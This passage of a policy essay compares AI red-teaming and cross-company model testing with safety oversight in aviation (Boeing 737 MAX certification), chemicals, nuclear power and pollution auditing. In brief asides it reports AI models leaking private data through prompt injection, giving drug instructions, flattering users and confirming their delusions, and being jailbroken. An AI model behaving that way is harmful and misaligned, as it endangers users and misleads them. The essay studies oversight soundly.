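More searching would have helped only up to a point. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that defences can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Developers must assume that a model reading untrusted text could produce any output, including any private information it has been given. The surest protection would be to stop Copilot from reading strangers' emails and confidential files together, but reading all of a user's material is much of what customers pay for. Microsoft accepted some of this risk when it released the product, and a red team that only identifies risks could not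 make that choice.

Microsoft describes another Copilot flaw in its latest report, which outsiders found. Attackers could have used the assistant to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records from another system and found no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

### How much does the team miss?

Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how typical these failures are. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote about their own team and chose their own case studies. They do not report how many flaws the team found, how many the product teams fixed, or how many were discovered only after release. Bing Chat and EchoLeak are a biased sample in the other direction, because harms the team catches before launch rarely make the news.

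Microsoft has some of the data for a better answer. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. For each confirmed flaw, the company could check whether the red team had tested the product and found the flaw, and whether the product team had known about it and released the product anyway. Publishing the totals would show how often each step failed, without revealing attack methods.

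Microsoft could also estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having two teams test the same product without sharing their findings. Suppose the red team finds 20 flaws and a hired firm finds 15, with ten found by both. The red team has found two-thirds of the flaws the firm found. If it has also found about two-thirds of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The two teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five are still unknown. The true number will be higher if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, as EchoLeak may have been.

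## Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

Microsoft's red team can report a danger, but Microsoft decides whether to release the product. A US aircraft maker can't make that decision alone, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government's aviation safety regulator, has to approve each new model before airlines can fly it. But the FAA authorises the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX was approved through this process, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

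The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed account of what Boeing and the FAA knew. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. It is partisan and often angry, but its claims about who knew what rest largely on Boeing's own emails and test records.

### How delegation works

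Congress first allowed regulators to delegate certification work this way in the 1920s, and regulators in other countries also do so. An engineer who has spent years on a flight-control system knows it better than a visiting inspector can, and the FAA could not hire enough inspectors to check everything itself. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

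Delegation covers two kinds of approval. A type certificate approves a design. An airworthiness certificate, which comes at the end of production, confirms that one aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. An aircraft can match its approved design and still be dangerous if the design itself is dangerous.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers, each of whom dealt regularly with an FAA official. Under a programme it created in 2005 and completed in 2009, the FAA authorises the company instead. An experienced company can then choose and manage the engineers with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one for every 62 representatives.

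The representatives resemble the security champions in software teams, except that they have legal powers. When they act for the FAA, the law requires them to be independent of Boeing, but Boeing still pays and supervises them. Boeing's managers and advisers also handled most of their contact with the FAA, which spared the agency many routine questions but made it harder for a representative to raise a doubt with the FAA. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check "is no longer there."

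The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Defenders of delegation can point to the years from 2010 to 2018, when US airlines had a single passenger death while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. Delegation evidently did not produce a steady stream of dangerous aircraft. But that record also reflects good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and most flights used designs that had been in service for years, so it is weaker evidence of how well the system handles new designs.

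### MCAS and the ten-second test

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an aircraft from 1967, with larger engines that made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

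In November 2012 Boeing simulated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic", the most severe hazard category in aircraft certification. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. One session with one pilot can't show how long most pilots would take, but test pilots are unusually skilled, so the result was a strong reason to test more people.

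Boeing's staff had several other warnings, which the House committee's staff pieced together from internal records:

| Date | What people at Boeing knew or asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond | Engineers recorded it in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but nobody appears to have told the FAA |
| December 2015 | An authorised representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still relying on one sensor |
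| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS move the tail further at low speed | Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | Colleagues discounted the concern and made minor adjustments |

Boeing's tests therefore covered the dangerous system, and its employees identified the weaknesses that later contributed to both crashes. A tester who knew less about aircraft might never have asked about the sensor. The failures came later, in reporting the weaknesses and acting on them.

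### Why the FAA did not hear

At least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second response. Boeing told the investigators that it had no record of giving the FAA the documents containing the result, and that it had not been required to. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said that when he approved the stronger version of MCAS, he did not know about the result, that MCAS used a single sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly. If the result did not reach the engineer in charge, deliberate concealment from the regulator can't be the whole explanation.

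Boeing had a strong motive to make MCAS seem unimportant. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, it would have had to cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the total discount could have approached $400 million.

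In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative concurred. Boeing's lawyer later objected that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but according to the meeting's record this applied only inside Boeing. The wording mattered because the FAA was supposed to give new functions closer attention. Much as at Meta, the people who wanted a quick approval supplied the description that helped determine how closely the product would be reviewed.

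The representatives were also responsible only for checking whether the aircraft complied with written requirements, and no rule obliged them to report other concerns. When Boeing reviewed the June 2016 concern about repeated activation, it concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". A representative could accept that conclusion and fulfill his duties even if he still thought the aircraft might be dangerous. AI features have far fewer written requirements than aircraft, so a tester who reported only violations would leave out even more safety concerns.

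On 30 March 2016, hours after its managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. FAA test pilots in another office knew, because it affected tests they took part in, but they did not tell their colleagues. The investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

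On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. The same Lion Air aircraft had survived the fault a day earlier, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the tail control. Cutting the power was the correct response, but Boeing relied on crews to work that out without having told them that MCAS existed.

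A review that the FAA commissioned from a group of aviation authorities concluded that if the agency's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have noticed that it could overpower the pilots' other controls. This is plausible, though the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight after two crashes. It also assumes that FAA managers would have backed their staff.

### Pressure on both sides

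In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and the head of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn, told the investigators that they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem. Representatives can feel pressure and resist it, so the survey does not show how many approvals were wrong. The worry about reporting pressure still matters a great deal, because the system depends on representatives speaking up.

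The problem also arose at the engine maker GE Aviation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also by Democratic staff, describes how Richard Kucera, an engineer there, had to check engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass those checks. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

The FAA's own employees had doubts about delegation too. In a survey that a contractor ran for the agency between October 2019 and February 2020, 54% of respondents in the certification service, and 43% across the whole aviation safety organisation, said the FAA did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the organisation's 7,147 members replied, and unhappy people may have been more likely to do so. If everyone who did not reply was content with delegation, the 43% would amount to about 11% of the workforce, so the survey shows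 that hundreds of safety staff were worried but not that most were.

More than half of the certification respondents also thought that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee complained that companies keep "going up the chain until they get the answers they want". The House committee's staff found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including disputes over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

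The best evidence that such experts could be right comes from the 787's lithium batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that a colleague had warned managers of the danger of an uncontrolled fire because the battery had no fireproof enclosure. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2011. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke within weeks of each other, and the agency grounded the fleet. To get the aircraft flying again, Boeing put the battery in a metal box that vented outside. Collins said the engineer had originally proposed this design.

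Experts can also be too cautious, and part of a manager's job is to weigh their objections. Both congressional reports draw heavily on people whose advice had been rejected, so they can't show how often the managers were right. But the FAA's specialists and managers were formally independent of Boeing, which did not choose or pay them and could not dismiss them. Managers could still override the specialists, just as OpenAI's managers overrode its testers in April 2025.

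The FAA's goals made this more likely. It reorganised its certification service in 2017 partly to make approvals faster and more predictable. Treating quick approvals as success gives an agency's managers a milder version of the incentive a product manager has before a launch. A month before the MAX was approved, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned that it was against "human nature" to assume that a company under financial pressure would always judge its own compliance correctly. The unions had an interest in keeping that work for their members, but what happened with the MAX supported their argument.

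### The 2020 law and the expert panel

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to approve each of Boeing's representatives individually and give them advisers at the agency. This restored some of the direct contact they had lost. The FAA also had to check the company's assumptions about how people would behave before delegating work on safety-critical design features. For MCAS, this check would have covered the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

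In 2021 Boeing also separated the management of its representatives from the design engineers and business units, and a year later it gave them an ombudsperson. This made the representatives more like a central team.

Congress had also ordered an outside review by experts, including specialists from NASA and the FAA. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. The resulting 2024 FAA report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

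The panel judged that Boeing's restructuring had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Boeing could still punish a representative through pay or the ranking that helped decide furloughs. Some representatives who had raised concerns said their managers then treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for.

Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. The company supervisor who controlled an engineering representative's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work. Engineers who still depended on the same managers had the same reasons to stay quiet as before the reorganisation.

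Boeing also provided no measurements of its reforms' effect when the panel asked for them. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of its executives' annual incentive award for 2022. The panel's evidence was mostly qualitative, so it doesn't show how common retaliation was. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

The House committee's staff had wanted representatives to take any concern straight to the FAA. The panel, however, found that FAA employees were already asking representatives about matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's suppliers, and recommended that the agency stop pressing them to answer. Employees may tell representatives less if they regard them as the FAA's informants, and some already hesitated to discuss compliance with them.

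Both concerns are reasonable, but the ten-second result stayed inside Boeing because disclosure was left to each representative's discretion. It would be better to require Boeing itself to give the FAA any test result that contradicts a safety assumption, whether or not the result breaks a rule. The representatives would then have a specific duty to check that the company had done so, and would not have to volunteer bad news about their employer.

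The panel also heard that FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's representatives, the people closest to the evidence, without consulting either group. This could still happen four years after Congress investigated the MAX.

### Certificates in alternating weeks

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems. FAA inspectors then issued the certificates for each of these aircraft themselves.

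In August 2023, FAA oversight officials asked their superiors to restore Boeing's authority, according to a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general that Senator Maria Cantwell cited in a letter for the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). The officials said that quality was steadily improving, but the inspector general found that the FAA's own data showed a decline. In January 2024, before anyone had approved the request, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-flight. The inspector general told the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet, and the agency agreed to do so by 30 September 2025.

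On 26 September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced a trial in which it and Boeing would issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, starting on 29 September. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own over the previous eight months. The agency gave Boeing back the authority to certify all aircraft of both types from 20 July.

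Alternating weeks have an advantage over a before-and-after comparison because gradual improvement in Boeing's factories, or two months of bad parts from a supplier, would affect both sets of weeks about equally. An aircraft also takes longer than a week to build, so workers could hardly have built better ones for the FAA's weeks.

The FAA's announcement does not give the number of aircraft, the number of findings, their severity or the difference that would have counted as too large. It also does not identify who made the findings, so it is less clear what the FAA compared. If whoever was issuing the certificates that week made them, similar numbers would suggest that Boeing's representatives were about as vigilant as the FAA's inspectors. If FAA inspectors made the findings in both sets of weeks, similar numbers would show that production quality held steady, but not whether Boeing's representatives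 would have caught the same faults.

Boeing also knew who would be checking in any given week. A manager with a doubtful aircraft could have held it back until Boeing's turn, or ordered an extra inspection before the FAA's. There is no public evidence that anyone did this, but nothing in the trial's design prevented it. If the FAA had inspected better aircraft as a result, equal numbers of findings would mean that Boeing's representatives were missing more problems than the FAA.

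Boeing's representatives also knew they were in a trial and that the company would regain its authority if they did well, so they had good reason to be thorough in all of their weeks. The comparison measured how they worked while the FAA was watching and Boeing had yet to regain its authority, but the FAA needed to know how they would work afterwards.

Eight months may also be too short to learn about rare, serious faults. Suppose each side certifies 250 aircraft and 2% of them have such a fault, or five on average. If the FAA catches every one and Boeing's representatives catch only 60%, there is still about a 30% chance that Boeing's representatives will report at least as many as the FAA. Scratched panels and missing paperwork are common enough for a fair comparison, but finding equal numbers of those is weak evidence that both sides are equally good at catching faults that could bring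 down an aircraft.

The FAA could have run a stronger test with the same inspectors by waiting until Boeing presented an aircraft as finished and only then choosing at random who would certify it. That would have left no time to move doubtful aircraft. Unannounced repeat inspections of aircraft Boeing had already certified would have been better still, because both sides would have examined the same aircraft and the FAA could have counted what Boeing missed.

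Even a perfect comparison would not have covered faults that neither side looks for. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning light required by the approved design was not working on most 737 MAX aircraft. The light was meant to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. An authorised representative accepted Boeing's plan to postpone the repair until 2020, and the company had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the Lion Air crash. If Boeing and FAA inspectors had taken turns certifying those aircraft without testing the light, both would have missed the fault, and comparing their findings would not have revealed it.

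The FAA had another reason to return certificate signing to Boeing. Its inspectors can then spend more time watching earlier stages of assembly, where they may notice a mistake before other parts cover it. That could make aircraft safer even if Boeing's representatives are slightly worse at the final check. This reason concerns the best use of scarce inspectors, so it would hold whatever the trial had found. The trial is encouraging but weak evidence that Boeing's representatives can replace the FAA's inspectors, and publishing the figures would let outsiders judge its strength.

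## Self-regulation and peer inspection among chemical makers, nuclear operators and AI companies

Boeing's authorised representatives knew the aircraft well but depended on Boeing for their pay. The FAA's own inspectors were independent, but there were few of them. People at other companies in the same industry also know the technology, and their careers don't depend on the product under inspection. US nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar with AI models. The chemical industry started with a weaker arrangement, in which companies agreed on common rules and graded their own compliance.

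### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could suffer for another's carelessness. The industry's US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

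King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a chemical industry code that listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. A company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the industry association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

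### Did members pollute less?

US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year, so researchers could check the code's effect without relying on the companies' self-assessments. In a 2000 study, King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

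Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After the programme started, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. In absolute terms, the yearly rate of emissions cuts rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about two points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside attention to companies that had not joined.

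Their evidence that members did no better is stronger than their evidence that members did worse. The gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this test relied on few cases. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made members look dirtier.

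Companies choose whether to join, so a difference between members and non-members may reflect the kind of company that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this effect. If regulators in New Jersey make Dow clean up a plant there, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana can therefore show the effect of membership itself.

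An early version of the study found no reduction in pollution per worker, and some of its calculations showed an increase of 7–9%. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel about four years of the average decline among all the plants. The method assumes that changes at one plant do not affect pollution at another. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from a plant in New Jersey to one in Louisiana, the Louisiana plant's emissions would rise and the study would wrongly attribute the increase to the code.

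The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

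Companies may have followed the code more faithfully on accidents than on emissions because an explosion destroys their own equipment, injures their own workers and gets into the news, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A voluntary code for AI companies might likewise do more to prevent assistants from deleting customers' files than from flattering customers.

### Outside certification

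From 2005 the association required outside certification. Accredited auditing firms visited each member's headquarters and plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. If the original programme had failed because nobody checked the self-assessments, members' performance should have improved after certification began.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

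The auditors were probably checking the wrong thing. In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic and colleagues explain that a company had to prove it had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress towards them, but the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. An auditor could therefore do the job honestly and well at a plant that polluted as much as ever. The outside certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot's risk management had the same limitation.

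A possible alternative explanation in the draft is that certification achieved little because the law already required most of what the auditors were checking. Government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code by 2002, compared with 13% in 1988. If so, the result is weaker evidence against outside audits in an industry with few rules.

### Inspectors on loan

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that sets standards for plants and inspects them. After the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

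An INPO inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, and a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other plants for that one inspection and may not work for the utility that owns the plant being inspected. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site, where it watches operators handle simulated emergencies and, if possible, a real startup or shutdown. Its report is not a checklist, because INPO does not want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

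INPO inspects every site every two years, which is expensive. Its 2010 budget was $99 million for 66 sites, or about $1.5 million per site. It pays its staff as much as the industry does, which government agencies often can't. The visiting engineers also take ideas back to their own plants.

Peer inspectors combine much of a product team's knowledge with some of an outsider's independence. An engineer from another plant knows how a control room works in practice, and her promotion does not depend on the inspected plant getting a good report. But she has a stake in the industry's reputation. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, called nuclear operators "hostages of each other" because an accident at any plant could threaten them all. She therefore has equally strong reasons to find a dangerous plant and to keep the news from the public.

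### Grades, premiums and the regulator

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 40% of sites get a 1, 40–50% get a 2, and 10–15% get a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. At an annual conference, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. At dinner, INPO publicly congratulates the plants with a 1, and a former nuclear executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

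INPO shares the grades only with chief executives and site managers, but other people sometimes learn them. A union branch, IBEW Local 97 (2021), told its members that their plant was rated 2 and would hopefully become a 1. It described the scale as running from 1 to 4, perhaps because no plant had received a 5 for so long.

A bad grade also costs operators money, because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's grades and charges top-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably face losing its cover. No utility has ever left, and the insurer has never had to carry out its threat because nobody doubts it. The chemical association had never expelled a member either, but that was because its threat was weak.

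The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's nuclear safety regulator, backs up both. It inspects plants itself and can close them. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO later condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

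The oil-spill commission regards this as the case that established INPO's authority. It is also evidence that INPO could do little alone, because its inspectors had found the problem and reported it to the company years before anyone lost a job. Their criticism had much more effect once the plant was closed and the owner needed permission to reopen it.

### How much did the inspections help?

By 2010, US nuclear plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and what the oil-spill commission calls collective radiation accident rates had fallen by a factor of six. The commission gives INPO part of the credit.

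It is hard to know how large that part should be. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, also credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, gives "the bulk of the credit" to the utilities' own teams. Reactors also earn nothing while shut down, so operators had a commercial reason to prevent emergency shutdowns even without inspections.

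Researchers could compare chemical companies inside Responsible Care with those outside it, but they cannot do the same for INPO because every nuclear utility belongs to it. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, a programme's effect is difficult to measure when almost the whole industry adopts it at once. The evidence for INPO therefore consists of before-and-after figures and episodes like Peach Bottom. It is consistent with a large benefit, but it is much weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

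The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial. The utilities' top executives also make up its board, which at one time consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO does not publish its reports, so outsiders can't compare its grades with what later happened at each plant.

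### When companies keep their promises

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested Responsible Care, argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use the threat of regulation, or pressure from campaigners, to discipline their members. He adds that programmes need a clear and impartial check on compliance. The oil-spill commission similarly concluded that industry self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it.

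The commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes that filled a gap in regulation. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities followed their own plan for storing toxic coal ash after political opposition blocked regulation. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The commission picked two failures and did not count the voluntary schemes that worked.

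The chemical companies, though, did have a regulator, and the public could look up their emissions, so outside pressure on the industry as a whole was evidently not enough. The pressure has to fall on the particular company that breaks its promise, and Responsible Care may have made that less likely. King and Lenox warn that a common code can act as a "smoke screen", since a dirty company that has signed it looks the same as a clean one. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, a bad grade raised a particular utility's premiums, embarrassed its chief executive and could bring in the NRC.

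It also matters whether the organisation that sets the standards lobbies for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying against stricter regulation. Industry officials told the oil-spill commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The chemical association also had both roles, having been founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. Nuclear operators lobby through a separate organisation, so INPO has no lobbying position of its own to weaken when it demands more of a plant.

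### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results together on 27 August. These tests differed from a nuclear inspection in almost everything except the testers' expertise:

| | Nuclear inspections | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every two years, at working plants | Once, in summer 2025, on released models |
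| Access | Two weeks on site, plus the plant's data | The models, with some safeguards relaxed |
| Who sees the results | Executives, and the regulator if a problem is serious | Everyone |
| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums, peer pressure, possible closure | Bad publicity |

Anthropic did not judge any of the models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped more readily with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, among other things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than Anthropic had expected.

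OpenAI (2025) replied in its own report that the weaknesses generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had already seen o3's strength in internal tests. Anthropic's tests mainly confirmed these problems. They added more by covering situations that OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing by the people it worked for.

Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, which OpenAI had not measured before releasing its flattering update to GPT-4o in April. A peer that ran these tests on the update before its release would have been checking for the right problem. But testing for sycophancy had not enabled Anthropic to remove it from its own Claude models, which were regularly sycophantic too and sometimes confirmed users' delusions, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

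OpenAI, in turn, found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, and were still often wrong when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more. The two companies had chosen different balances between refusing to answer and answering wrongly, and a rival was well placed to question a balance that the developer's own staff had grown used to. The Claude models were also less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

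OpenAI's tests were less suited to Claude than to its own models. In one, a user tries over several messages to make the model break its developer's instructions, and the Claude models did better than any of OpenAI's. But people had written those messages by probing OpenAI's models for weak points, and the test replayed them word for word to Claude, whose weak points may be quite different. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. Nuclear inspectors can ask a plant's staff about a strange reading before recording it as a fault.

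The results were also partly out of date when they appeared, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August. A reactor changes slowly enough for an inspection every two years to be useful, but peer inspection of AI models would have to happen before each major release, which would mean showing an unreleased product to a competitor.

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and wrote about making "future iterations" easier, but both companies had taken part voluntarily and either could stop. Briefly reports that soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access to its models in a dispute over the terms of use. A nuclear utility in a dispute with other utilities would still have to let their engineers inspect its plant or explain its refusal to its insurer.

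Competition is the largest obstacle to going further. When INPO began, regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so an engineer on loan to another utility learned little that could hurt it. An AI researcher on loan to a rival might learn how it trains its models. The oil-spill commission expected the same problem among drilling companies and proposed a separate safety institute that would have its own inspectors, get help from experts on loan, and be required to protect trade secrets. AI companies could give such an institute their best tests and let its permanent staff run them on unreleased models. Each model would then undergo tests devised by experts who did not build it, and no competitor would see the model before its release.

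## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they check

A company that doesn't want competitors to see its product can hire an auditor instead. The auditor works for no rival and has a professional duty to report the truth. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. As a result, an auditor known for leniency may win more work than a strict one.

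Conflicts of interest like this are hard to measure because outsiders seldom know what an honest audit would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues got around this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) with an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In every audit market they knew of at the time, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

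### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that supported the experiment. The state's High Court then ordered the most polluting plants to get an outside audit every year. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

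The court had tried to prevent collusion. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. No audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row.

But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. At those prices, many auditors could make a profit only by skipping measurements. Before the experiment began, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

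The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years:

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
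| Backchecks | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

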